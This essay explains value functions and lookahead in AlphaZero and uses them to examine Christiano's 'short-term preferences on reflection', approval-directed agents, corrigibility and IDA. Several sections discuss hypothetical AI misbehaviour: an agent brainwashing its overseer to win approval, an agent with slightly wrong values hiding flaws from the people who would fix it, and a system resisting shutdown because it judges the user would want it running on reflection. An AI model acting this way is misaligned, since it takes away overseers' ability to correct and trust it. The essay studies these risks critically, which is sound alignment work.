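# Short-term value estimates and preferences on reflection

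## Value estimates, lookahead and preferences on reflection

An agent choosing its next step can quickly estimate how good each resulting situation looks, or work out at length where each option leads. Game-playing programs do both. The quick estimate comes from a value function, which gives each situation a number for how well things will go from there, such as the chance of winning. Programmers call the longer process lookahead, or search. Human judgement has a similar split. A person's preference as elicited is what they would say or choose now, without further thought, while their preference on reflection is what they would prefer after a long and well-conducted process of thought. Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, depend on preferences on reflection, and people discussing these proposals have used game search to illustrate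 what reflection does to a first impression.

### The 2019 exchange about AlphaZero

One such discussion took place in the comments under Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019). IDA (iterated distillation and amplification) is Paul Christiano's scheme for training AI systems in two alternating steps. Amplification gives a system more time or help with a problem, and distillation trains a faster system to reproduce the slow process's output. Dai wrote the list partly as a reminder to himself, because he kept falling back into misunderstandings that earlier discussions had cleared up. In one entry he explains that most people now use "act-based agent" to mean an AI system that tries to satisfy someone's "short-term preferences-on-reflection", a phrase that itself needed explaining.

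A commenter defined a person's "short-term preferences on reflection" as what the person would want for the near future after thinking it over at length. The commenter gave the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the move its policy network ranks highest, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after an enormous amount of Monte Carlo tree search.

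The reply kept the example but changed the definitions. It defined short-term preferences as the value function one or a few moves out. If the algorithm is "reasonable", its short-term preference on reflection is the true function P(I win the game | I make this move), the probability of winning given that move. The reply added that one could also talk about intermediate degrees of reflection.

For a program, "preference" can simply mean the order in which it ranks moves or positions. "Short-term" is easier to misread. It describes the thing preferred, such as a next move or an immediate situation, but doesn't specify how far ahead the reasons for preferring it lie. For example, someone deciding whether to send an angry letter tonight is choosing between two near-term actions, but the best reason not to send it may be a working relationship that will last for years. An hour's thought may make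 the person aware of that reason without changing what they want from the job. AlphaZero is a clearer example. More search can change how it ranks moves but not what counts as winning, because the rules of the game determine that.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Value functions are much older than AlphaZero. Claude Shannon wrote one for chess in 1949, and Chessprogramming Wiki's *Evaluation* reproduces it. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each badly placed pawn subtracts half a point, each legal move adds a tenth of a point, and the program subtracts the opponent's total from its own. This count is quick to compute but often wrong, since it is based only on the current position. A program that could search every line to the end of the game would not need it. Its evaluations would all be −1, 0 or 1, for a loss, a draw or a win, and it could find the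 best move by looking only one move ahead. Exact values are mostly out of reach, so chess programs use estimates and search ahead to compensate for their inaccuracy.

Minimax is the exact way of looking ahead in a game of this kind. The program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on until every line ends in a result. It then works backwards, giving each position the value of the best continuation for the program if the program is to move, or the worst if the opponent is to move. The value this gives the current position is its minimax value, the result when both sides play perfectly from there on.

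Chess has far too many lines of play to search them all, so a practical program stops after some number of moves and applies its value function to the positions it has reached. These positions are the leaves of the search tree, and a value function used this way is called a leaf evaluator. The reasoning above the leaves is sound, but all its results depend on the leaf values. Stockfish, the program that AlphaZero played against in 2017, worked roughly this way. Human experts had designed its evaluation, and it used a search method called alpha-beta, which computes minimax while skipping branches that cannot affect the answer.

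*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which replaces both the expert evaluation and alpha-beta. A neural network evaluates each position. It outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a single value, which estimates the expected outcome on a scale where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. AlphaZero searches with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which samples lines of play one after another, concentrating on the moves that look promising.

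AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go, used much the same search, and Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described it step by step. For every move *a* in every position *s* that the search has visited, it stores a visit count N, an average value Q and the probability P that the policy gave the move. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest total of

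Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

U is a bonus that is larger for moves the policy favours and shrinks as the search visits them. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search adds the position to the tree and carries its value back along the path, raising N by one for each move and recomputing Q as the mean of all evaluations returned through that move. When the search ends, the program plays either the most visited move or one drawn at random, weighted by visit count. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

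"Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling, and the earlier versions of AlphaGo played some lines out to the end with fast, partly random moves. AlphaGo Zero dropped these playouts, so unless a simulation reaches the end of the game, all its information about who is winning comes from the value function.

The same search also trains the network. AlphaZero plays games against itself, choosing each move by MCTS, and scores every finished game as z = −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

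(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term grows as the value *v* gets further from the actual result. The second grows as the policy *p* gets further from π, the move probabilities produced by the search. The last keeps the parameters small so that the network does not overfit. A better network makes the search stronger, a stronger search provides better targets for training the network, and the cycle repeats. People who write about IDA cite AlphaZero as an example because search amplifies the network and training distils the search back into the network.

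Silver and colleagues reported that the finished program won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, with a minute for each move. It examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Go players still use the approach routinely. Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that most of those who practise against a program now use KataGo, David Wu's open-source project from 2020, which cut the computation needed to train a strong Go program from scratch about 40-fold.

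The AlphaGo Zero results show most clearly how much search adds to the network's first impression. Silver and colleagues entered the network in a tournament without search, playing whichever move its policy rated most probable. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The early AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144, so the network's first impression was already good. With search, at five seconds a move, the same network reached 5,185.

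### Two meanings of "short-term preference"

The two comments from 2019 equate short-term preferences with different parts of AlphaZero. In the first comment, a short-term preference is the output of the policy, while in the reply it is the output of the value function, applied to positions one or a few moves ahead. Both outputs give a ranking of the next moves. In a well-trained network the rankings will often agree, but they don't have to, because training pulls the two outputs towards different targets.

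The policy learns to predict which move the search will choose after a limited amount of lookahead, so it already incorporates results from earlier searches. If it gives a move a probability of 0.9, the search will very likely settle on that move, but the player may still be losing badly, with every alternative worse. The value function learns to predict the result of the game. It can therefore indicate that a position is hopeless, which a policy cannot, and compare positions from different lines of play, as a leaf evaluator must. On the first commenter's definition, then, reflection replaces a guess about which move to make with a better-informed choice. On the reply's definition, it replaces an estimated chance of winning with the true one. The reply's claim is stronger and more testable because it specifies the end point of reflection, whereas the first comment specifies only that a lot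 of search has taken place.

AlphaZero estimates the expected outcome of a game, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, rather than P(I win). AlphaGo Zero did estimate P(I win), since its games of Go ended only in a win or a loss. Under AlphaZero's scoring, a guaranteed draw has the same value as an even gamble between winning and losing. Draws are not rare in chess, and Silver and colleagues mention the common belief that the game is a draw under optimal play. When draws cannot occur, the expected outcome is 2P − 1, where P is the probability of winning, so it ranks moves in the same order as P.

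### A game of three moves

A very small game without draws shows how the value function and the minimax value can differ. The player moves, the opponent replies, and the player makes the last move. The player can open with A, which takes the opponent's queen, or B, which takes nothing. The value function puts the chance of winning at 0.80 after A and 0.55 after B. The opponent can answer A with a1 or a2, and B with b1 or b2. After a1, b1 or b2, one of the player's two possible last moves wins and the other loses, but after a2 both lose.

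| Opening move | Estimate after the opening move | Opponent's reply | Estimate after the reply | The player's two last moves | Minimax value after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (takes the queen) | 0.80 | a1 | 0.78 | one wins, one loses | 1 |
| A (takes the queen) | 0.80 | a2 | 0.75 | both lose | 0 |
| B (quiet) | 0.55 | b1 | 0.60 | one wins, one loses | 1 |
| B (quiet) | 0.55 | b2 | 0.45 | one wins, one loses | 1 |

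The player prefers A by a wide margin when going by the estimate one step ahead. This is what the reply means by a short-term preference. A piece count like Shannon's would also rank A higher, since a queen is worth nine pawns and B wins no material.

Working backwards from the end, with perfect play on both sides, reverses the choice between A, taking the queen, and B, the quiet move. After a1 the player has a winning last move, so a1 is worth 1. After a2 the player has no winning move, so a2 is worth 0. The opponent therefore answers A with a2, so A loses and is worth 0. After B the player has a winning reply whether the opponent chooses b1 or b2, so B wins and is worth 1.

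The estimates after the replies are no more reliable than those after the opening moves. The won position a1 gets 0.78 and the lost position a2 gets 0.75, almost the same, while b2, which is also won, gets less than a2. The game also shows how MCTS and minimax calculate values differently. Suppose the first simulation through A stops right after the capture and returns 0.80, and the second continues to a2 and returns 0.75. Q for move A is then their mean, 0.775. Minimax would set the value of A from the opponent's best reply alone, whereas MCTS averages over all its samples, and this average comes to reflect the best reply only as visits concentrate there.

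Many positions in real chess have this structure, and for some of them the answer is known. Victor Zakharov and Vladimir Makhnichev used the Lomonosov supercomputer at Moscow State University to tabulate perfect play for endgames with seven or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns. *Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog post that proposes testing AlphaZero on such positions, mentions wins in these tables that take more than 500 moves, many of which no program of the time could find without the tables. The minimax value of these endgames is as definite as in the game of three moves, even though it is hard to see from a glance at the board.

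First impressions can also wrongly reject a good move. *How AlphaZero Wins* (2017) examines three of the ten published games from AlphaZero's match with Stockfish and reports that in each one AlphaZero gave up a piece for compensation that did not fully emerge until at least 15 or 20 moves later. A piece count taken right after the sacrifice would have scored it as a loss. Three games from a single match cannot establish how often this happens, but they show that the consequences that decide a game can come well after the point where a short search would stop.

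### Unlimited and limited thought

In the game of three moves, anyone can finish the search by hand. The result, 0 for A and 1 for B, matches the reply's claim if "true" values are those under perfect play by both sides. "True" could also refer to play against a fallible opponent, and taking the queen would sometimes win against one who sometimes overlooks a2. Nobody can finish the search in chess, so there the claim is about the values a search would settle on if it ran forever. The word "reasonable" matters here because the claim needs a proof that the particular search settles on the right values, which mathematicians have given for some versions of MCTS. A person thinking about what to want has no rulebook that defines a win. So one question is what unlimited thought would yield, first in a game and then outside it.

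The other is what a limited amount of search or deliberation yields, which matters more in practice because every actual search or deliberation stops somewhere. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, stress that superhuman play need not be perfect, and they study the gap in Connect Four and Chomp, where play can be checked against the correct answers. In the game of three moves, a search that stops after the opponent's reply doesn't reach the end of the game. It relies on the four estimates 0.78, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45, and even if it uses them without error, its choice of move is only as good as they are. A person who thinks a decision over for an evening or a month is in much the same position. An AI system that tries to serve someone's preferences on reflection has to rely on such limited thinking, whether the person or the system does it.

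## The case for serving short-term preferences on reflection

In 2014, Paul Christiano noted that most writing on AI safety imagined a machine that pursues goals and asked how to give it goals people would accept. He proposed an assistant that takes the action its user would favour after thinking the matter over for a long time. Such an assistant needs no theory of what the user ultimately wants. He developed the idea over several essays, and when readers disagreed about what he meant, he explained it with the phrase "short-term preferences on reflection".

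### Approval in place of goals

Christiano's first version has a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate the actions himself. Christiano called such an agent approval-directed. Christiano suggested limiting Hugh's imagined deliberation to something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, because very long thought might change a person's priorities in surprising ways.

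Christiano granted that the design has a drawback: an approval-directed chess player makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the good moves. Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both of them, so the weaker judge limits how well Arthur performs. But the design makes Hugh's job manageable. An overseer who judges outcomes must in principle be able to evaluate the whole future of the universe, while one who judges actions can start out simple and improve alongside the agent. Christiano also expected mistakes to be milder. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur puts in little effort, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from the people who would fix it.

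Hugh's approval ratings have to work like a value function, reflecting how well things will go after each action. If he rated the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur would choose the action most likely to be best, regardless of how bad the outcome would be if he were wrong. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Under the 1-or-0 ratings, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so Arthur drives. Suppose Hugh instead gives turning back 0.999 whenever the bridge would have held, since a detour is only a minor inconvenience, and still gives 0 to driving onto a bridge that collapses. Turning back now has an expected rating above 0.99, so Arthur turns back.

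A reader of the essay worried that Arthur might win approval by corrupting Hugh's judgement. In one example, a simulated Hugh hears a description of each possible plan and turns a dial to show how much he approves. A wide enough search will find a description that brainwashes him. The reply was that Hugh should be smarter than the process that generates the plans, and that single actions offer less room for tricks than long sequences. Christiano's own remedy was to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too, so that Arthur would not look for errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would disapprove of his doing so. The reader answered that this seemed to move the errors down a level without removing them.

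### Act-based agents and the off switch

Christiano later noticed the same pattern in other designs. In *Act-based agents*, a page on the wiki Arbital, he grouped approval-directed agents with imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. He called all three act-based, a name he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). All three focus on the user's short-term instrumental preferences, which are things the user wants soon and as a means to something else, such as an appointment on Tuesday that inconveniences nobody.

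Christiano admitted that he couldn't say exactly where such preferences end. Someone watching a machine play chess might want it to castle, to keep its bishop, to win the game, to earn respect for the research team, and ultimately to help them live a fulfilling life. These preferences differ in many ways, and he didn't know which differences mattered for safety.

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) applies this idea to AI oversight. He wanted AI systems that would help him find out whether he built the right system and fix it if not, stay informed about its behavior, clarify his preferences, and acquire resources and keep effective control of them. An agent that does these things is corrigible in his broad sense, of which respecting an off switch is only a small part. An act-based agent switches off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers it to, so it needs no special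 incentive. An agent that shared the overseer's long-term values might also switch off, but only while it judged that doing so served those values. If it had the values slightly wrong, Christiano argued, the agent and the overseer would become adversaries.

The wish to stay in control is hard to serve because a person can lose control without noticing. Wei Dai gave examples in the comments on Evan Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019). Someone who changes their mind after hearing an argument from their own AI system may no longer be in control and not realise it. Someone may also fail to see that a resource is valuable, and so never ask for more of it. An assistant that served only the user's present sense of being in control could simply keep the user reassured. Christiano concluded that a preference for being in control, or for being well informed, makes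 sense only as a preference on reflection. The user wants to be in control by the standard they would apply if they understood the situation.

### Six senses of "short" and "long"

Dai had meant those examples as an objection. He asked how an AI system that follows a human's understanding of which resources matter could compete with systems whose understanding is superhuman. He raised this again in September 2019, in a comment on an essay in which Christiano discussed whether people with aligned AI could copy the strategies unaligned AI systems use to gain influence. Dai argued that users can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and that an assistant that respects users' short-term preferences will also respect their mistakes.

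Christiano answered that by a short-term preference he meant something more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than an instruction to start a car company. Dai found this much broader than the appointments and bug fixes in the earlier essays. He suspected that the vague word "short-term" let Christiano assume narrow preferences when arguing that a system was safe and broad ones when arguing that it could compete.

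Christiano replied that he had never intended imitation learners and related methods to exceed their overseers' abilities. They were candidates for one step of a larger training scheme, and the system people would actually use would learn from an overseer much smarter than a human. He conceded that on the Arbital page he had used "narrow" the way others were now using "short-term".

Issa Rice, who was also trying to follow the discussion, then listed six ways a preference could be short or long and asked Christiano which he meant.

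| What varies | "Short" | "Long" | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The near future | The distant future | Short |
| Basis of choice | An estimate of how good the next action is | Open-ended pursuit of a goal | Short |
| Reflection | What the person would say now | What they would say after long, idealised thought | Long |
| Search | A limited search that misses interesting consequences | A search that finds them | Neither; this is about how good the AI is at optimising |
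| De dicto or de re | The AI aims at "whatever the user wants" | The AI aims at the particular things the user wants | Neither; the phrase allows both |
| Human checking | The human understands the reasons for an action unaided | The human can evaluate those reasons with a procedure that uses AI assistants | Neither |

The difference between the Latin terms matters when the user changes their mind. An assistant that aims at "whatever the user wants" will change its goal to match, while one that has come to want the Tuesday appointment itself may keep pursuing it.

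Rice had expected the phrase to settle all six questions, and guessed that it implied a far-reaching search and evaluation with AI help. Christiano replied that "short-term" specifies the time horizon and the basis of choice, "on reflection" specifies the amount of reflection, and the phrase leaves the other questions open. He thought a human with AI assistants might be a good way to find out what someone would prefer on reflection, but he called this a hypothesis and kept it out of the definition.

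His separation of search from reflection matters for the comparison with AlphaZero, where a long tree search plays the part of reflection. AlphaZero has only one process that can run for longer, while an assistant and its user have two. The user's reflection, real or hypothetical, determines which action is right, and the assistant searches for that action. An assistant could search very deeply and still be wrong about how its user would reflect.

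### The candy objection

Another participant could not see why "short" should refer to a time horizon. People like the taste of candy and junk food, and would still like it after long reflection, but they hold back because of the later harm. A system that served their short-term preferences on reflection would ignore that harm and give them candy. Even if "short" covered a hundred years, the system would still disregard anything people wanted for the time after that.

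Christiano replied that they had misunderstood each other. The preferences he had in mind are about what happens in the near future, but a person ranks near-term events by their consequences, including distant ones, so he treated the time horizon and the basis of choice as practically the same thing. He rarely thought about terminal preferences over the near future, meaning valuing the next hour for its own sake, and had not realised that anyone might read him that way.

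The two readings can be written down. Let U be the value a person would assign, after long thought, to an entire course of events. Christiano's reading ranks each available action *a* by

E[U | a],

the expected value of everything that follows from it. The candy reading keeps only the part of U that comes from the next hour or so. Suppose the taste of the candy is worth 2 and its effects on health over the years are worth −5. The candy reading scores eating it at 2 and Christiano's at −3, although both concern the same decision about the same piece of candy.

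His reply answers the candy example, but it makes the word "short-term" seem unnecessary. If the user ranks actions by all their consequences, a system that serves those rankings perfectly should act much like one that serves the user's long-run preferences perfectly. Christiano accepted this, writing that the distinction between short and long isn't very important when an AI system estimates preferences on reflection perfectly. It matters mostly for how a system can fall short of a perfect estimate.

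### How an imperfect system errs

The case for act-based agents therefore depends on the kinds of mistakes they make. Christiano described the correct interpretation of what the user wants as surrounded by a wide range of interpretations that are wrong but good enough. A system with any of these interpretations will ask the user what to do and refrain from manipulating them, and the user's answers will then move it towards the correct one. He argued that even the vaguest understanding of humans is enough to predict that the user would not approve of being killed.

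In *Corrigibility*, Christiano extended the argument to systems that build other systems. An agent with a distorted copy of its overseer's values will tend to pass the distortion on to its successors. A corrigible agent with the same distortion knows that the overseer would want it corrected, so it builds successors that come closer to what the overseer wants. He compared the first case to walking along a balance beam and the second to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

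Yudkowsky doubted that the basin of attraction around corrigibility is so wide. According to Christiano's comments on Arbital, the objection is that a machine that predicts human choices might learn a generalisation such as "the human approves of actions that maximise expected utility", with a slightly inhuman idea of utility built in. It could then conclude that the user would approve of some irreversible act, even one that kills the user. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction, and he saw no reason why a capable machine should find that harder to notice than a human does. He argued in *Corrigibility* that it is easier to tell whether an agent is being misled than to work out how to mislead it.

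Ryan Carey's objection on the same page is harder to dismiss. He agreed that small errors are harmless if the system chooses among ordinary human actions. But a system that looks for the action with the highest predicted approval searches a much larger space, and its predictions may be badly wrong for the action it ranks highest. Christiano had said that his discussion applied mostly to situations like those in training, and that other methods, such as adversarial training, would have to make the predictor reliable elsewhere. So the crater argument gives a good reason to expect sensible behaviour in familiar cases, but it doesn't cover the unusual actions that a strong search would find.

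Rice's notes, *Possibility of act-based agents*, record a related doubt about whether these agents differ from goal-directed ones at all. An approval-directed agent still maximises approval, and may have the usual reasons to cheat. The best way to predict the overseer might also involve creating goal-directed processes inside the agent, which could eventually take it over.

### Amplification and distillation

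All of this assumes that a system can work out what someone would think after long reflection. Nobody can reflect for a month on every email, so Christiano proposed approximating long reflection with iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). A personal assistant illustrates how IDA is meant to work. A human expert, H, first trains a model, A[0], to do the job by imitating H. A[0] has no skills that H lacks, but it works faster, and H can run many copies at once. In the amplification step, H does the job again, delegating parts of it to the copies. One finds a time for the client's weekly meetings, another chooses lunch, a third balances the client's budget, and H combines their work. The team is slow and expensive but makes better decisions than H or A[0] alone. In the distillation step, a new model, A[1], learns to reproduce the team's decisions quickly. H then works with copies of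 A[1], that team trains A[2], and the process repeats.

The amount of thinking can grow fast. One commenter supposed that each team consists of H and two copies of the latest model, and that A[0] contributes nothing. A[1] then imitates one person, A[2] imitates three, and A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1. After ten rounds, the model's quick answer imitates the joint work of 1,023 people. This lets a weak judge think for longer by dividing a long thought into small pieces that each look like ordinary human work.

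The scheme depends on at least three assumptions. Distillation must produce a model that behaves as its teachers would, with no new aims. Amplification must not introduce new aims either. Some humans must be able, with enough assistants, memory and time, to solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. Nobody had shown any of these to be true when Christiano proposed IDA, and Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set out to gather evidence on the last two.

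Distillation doesn't have to use imitation, and the alternative brings back the value function. The human could reward the model for each step from situation s₀ to s₁ by V(s₁) − V(s₀), where V is the human's intuitive sense of how good a situation is. A reader pointed out that over a series of steps the intermediate terms cancel,

[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [V(sₙ) − V(sₙ₋₁)] = V(sₙ) − V(s₀),

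so a model that maximises its total reward is just maximising V at the end. Judging a model step by step was supposed to avoid exactly this. The reply was that maximising V over a short period is acceptable, because the human still isn't using visible results to judge actions they do not understand.

### AlphaGo Zero as the model

Christiano made the comparison with game search in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). AlphaGo Zero's policy, p, learns to predict the move that the tree search will select. Each improvement in p also strengthens the search, so the training target changes as p learns. If the process converges, it does so at a fixed point where further search no longer changes p's probabilities.

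IDA replaces p with a fast policy A that predicts what the agent will decide, and replaces the tree search with a procedure that calls A many times. If A answers questions, the procedure can split a hard question into parts, put each part to A and assemble the answers. If A edits a set of notes, calling it repeatedly amounts to thinking longer. A then learns to give the result of the long procedure immediately.

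Christiano liked the comparison because AlphaGo Zero's training seemed to work without a reward function. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs one, and nobody knows how to write one that faithfully tracks what people care about. AlphaGo Zero repeatedly applies a procedure that improves its policy. If someone finds a procedure that makes a policy smarter and keeps it aligned, repeating it could produce a powerful, aligned system. He thought tree search for a simple goal in the real world would not qualify, but "think longer" might, provided the policy starts out close enough to aligned.

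A reader on the forum LessWrong later checked the essay against DeepMind's paper and found its account of AlphaGo Zero inaccurate. Christiano wrote that supervised learning trains p and the value function, v, and that "once we have these two functions" the program uses them to search. This sounds as if the networks are trained before the search begins, which fits the original AlphaGo better. AlphaGo Zero starts from random play and uses search throughout training, and without this there would be no moving target. Christiano also described the amplification step as tree search plus a rollout, one of the fast playouts that AlphaGo Zero had dropped. The reader wondered whether any of this affected the argument.

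Christiano's description of p chasing the search is correct, so the order of training doesn't affect the comparison. The rollouts matter more because they concern how the program judges who is winning. AlphaGo Zero's search relies mostly on v for this, and v is trained on the results of finished games. The simplest form of IDA trains only A and has no finished games. Commenters on the essay noted that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, so there is always a result to learn from, which keeps p from drifting away from reality. One of them asked whether A isn't also tied to reality through the humans who at some point must answer without its help. Another replied that it is when humans produce training data, but not while the system is running the amplification procedure on its own. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than iterated amplification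 in general and more likely to be stable. AlphaGo Zero's success is evidence that a fast policy can repeatedly absorb the results of slow search, but it is much weaker evidence about where that process leads without finished games to learn from.

Others doubted that safe distillation could keep up with unrestricted training. One commenter, far less hopeful than Christiano, guessed that there was a 5% chance that an aligned IDA system with general human-level abilities would take at most twice as long to build as an unrestricted one, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long.

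Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, rejects amplification but tries to keep approval-direction. He starts from Abram Demski's argument that an agent seeking a human's approval of the results may brainwash the human. An agent that instead submits each plan to the human's current judgement will drop the brainwashing plan, because the human, not yet brainwashed, dislikes it. In practice the agent would consider billions of plans or more, so it needs a learned model of the human's judgement. The model's evaluations may differ from the real person's, and it may lack the knowledge needed to evaluate an advanced technical plan.

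Byrnes offers human pride as an example of the mechanism. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval but won't trick him into giving it, because the Hugh in Alex's imagination is appalled by the trick as soon as Alex thinks of it. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined Hugh if his approval diverged from what is actually good. Byrnes answered that he had no plan for alignment and was only trying to understand the mechanism. The example makes it plausible that such an agent can exist, but it doesn't show how to keep such a stand-in accurate, a problem Christiano had proposed to address with amplification.

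### Dai's objections about shutdown and reflection

Once Dai understood that Christiano meant preferences on reflection, he saw a conflict with the original idea of corrigibility. The 2015 MIRI paper that defined it, by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, calls a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Such a system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or switch it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or report the damage, and preserves their ability to correct it even when it modifies itself. Suppose a user tries to switch off an AI system that believes the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. If the system serves the preference on reflection, it will resist the shutdown, whether or not its belief is correct.

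Christiano replied that he had never treated "corrigible" and "satisfies my short-term preferences on reflection" as synonyms. People have many short-term preferences, and one of them is normally that the system be corrigible. An act-based agent is corrigible if its user would want that on reflection, but the user might not. He added that it may be wise to enforce corrigibility in every case, even against the user's preference on reflection, to protect against error. Without such enforcement, he thought the agent would either behave corrigibly, do something the user would like better on reflection, or make a predictable mistake, which a smart enough system might avoid by understanding this discussion.

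The original definition was for the case in which the system is mistaken and doesn't know it. An agent that allows a shutdown only after estimating what the user would want on reflection is using an estimate that may be faulty to decide whether anyone can repair it. Christiano's defence works only if "the user wants the shutdown button to work" is much easier to get right than the rest of what the user wants. That is plausible for most users on most days. His willingness to enforce corrigibility separately suggests that he didn't want to depend on this assumption in every case.

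Rice and Dai were also puzzled by Christiano's claim that the user and the user on reflection would not disagree about how corrigible the system was. Rice observed that the point of reflection is to change people's minds, so a system that follows what users would want on reflection will often displease them now. Christiano answered that a well-calibrated system with a decent understanding of people should be right on average when it decides not to be corrigible. He cared about the user's "actual preferences", defined so that the user would choose an AI system that satisfies them over any other kind, though he doubted that any given process of reflection was sure to capture them.

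Dai's last objection was that the system has to learn more than corrigibility, which Christiano had argued is relatively easy to learn. A system could learn correctly that its user wants it to be corrigible today, but have a wrong idea of how the user would reflect, and so conclude that the user on reflection would want something else. It could also start the imagined reflection from a wrong picture of the user's present state of mind, or model the wrong person's reflection. Dai had not seen anyone defend the assumption that these things are easy to learn, and wasn't sure anyone had stated it. Christiano agreed that the system must still be trying to do the right thing, that nobody has a clear definition of the right thing, and that this was the main way he expected the approach to fail.

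Finding out whether a particular system has learned all this is also difficult. Hubinger liked act-based corrigibility as a target but did not see how an overseer could verify it. Showing that a system always behaves in a certain way would require testing it on every possible input, so he wanted a description of such a system's internals that an overseer could check by inspection. When Dai asked him exactly what he meant by act-based corrigibility, he said that no existing definition satisfied him.

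## Whether unlimited search turns estimates into true values

According to the 2019 reply, a reasonable algorithm with unlimited time to reflect would arrive at the true chance of winning after each move. A similar claim came up in 2024, when two people argued about whether AlphaZero aims at its reward, the number that scores a system's behaviour in training.

### Gwern and Turner on AlphaZero

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, wrote *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) partly to attack the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that pursue reward. He had already argued against this idea in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over the task when it can have only one. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would skip the pizza to get the reward. In 2023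 Turner added a note that the essay was about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards and do not search ahead.

AlphaZero does search ahead, and a commenter on the 2024 post accused Turner of treating it as an annoying exception. The commenter was apparently the essayist Gwern Branwen. The comment mentions the commenter's own work on a coin-flipping game, and that work is on Gwern's website. The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* also names Gwern as Turner's opponent on this thesis.

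Turner replied that his thesis held for AlphaZero too. He argued that training a leaf evaluator on a reward and then strengthening it with tree search does not make the whole system aim at the reward. The system might aim at something that accompanied reward in the past, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger". He would agree with Gwern if most of the "optimization power" came from MCTS applied directly to the reward, but he thought most of AlphaZero's came from the evaluator. Elsewhere in the comments, he noted that the program was still extremely good without search.

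Gwern answered that MCTS is asymptotically optimal. If the search expands the tree for long enough, it converges on the true game tree, with the real result at every leaf, and errors in the evaluator no longer affect the outcome. He called the network a cache, a store of earlier results that avoids recomputing them, and adding a cache doesn't change what a function computes. He also pointed out that Go and chess programs using MCTS give up pieces or territory to make a win safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind. The search is scored on winning and not on the margin, so keeping pieces that don't help it win adds nothing to its score.

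That habit is good evidence that these programs play to win and not to gain material. It doesn't show how much of this is due to search, because a value function that has learned only from wins and losses would also prefer a safe win to a large one. No game can show whether AlphaZero "wants" to win or "wants" its reward, because it gets +1 for winning and for nothing else. Gwern's claim that errors disappear is easier to settle, because it is mathematical.

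### How lookahead reduces errors

Let v(s) be the evaluator's estimate for position *s*, and V\*(s) its true value under perfect play. Let V₀(s) be v(s), or the actual result if the game is over. Looking one move further ahead gives

Vₕ(s) = the maximum of Vₕ₋₁(s′) over the positions *s′* that one move can reach,

or the minimum if the opponent is to move. If no line of play from *s* lasts longer than *h* moves, every line reaches a result before the search stops. The calculation then never uses v, so Vₕ(s) = V\*(s) however bad the evaluator is. Chess is finite in this sense because its rules end a game that goes on too long without a capture or a pawn move.

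Gwern's coin-flipping game is small enough to search completely. A player starts with $25, bets up to 300 times on a coin that lands in their favour 60% of the time, and can win at most $250. According to *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, most people in the original experiment played badly and earned $91 on average, while a good betting rule earns about $240. Working backwards through the whole decision tree gives exact values, but adds only $6.60 to what such a rule earns.

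Suppose the search has to stop early, and the evaluator is never wrong by more than *e*. Changing several numbers by at most *e* cannot change their maximum or minimum by more than *e*, so the error is at most *e* at every level above the leaves. Searching deeper may not reduce this error. If the evaluator overrates every unfinished position by exactly *e*, the search overrates the current position by *e* at any depth until it reaches the end of the game.

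Overrating everything equally does no harm, because it leaves the ranking of moves unchanged. Uneven errors can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the search prefers move *a* when *b* is really better. Then

V\*(a) ≥ Vₕ(a) − e ≥ Vₕ(b) − e ≥ V\*(b) − 2e,

so the chosen move is at most 2e worse than the best one.

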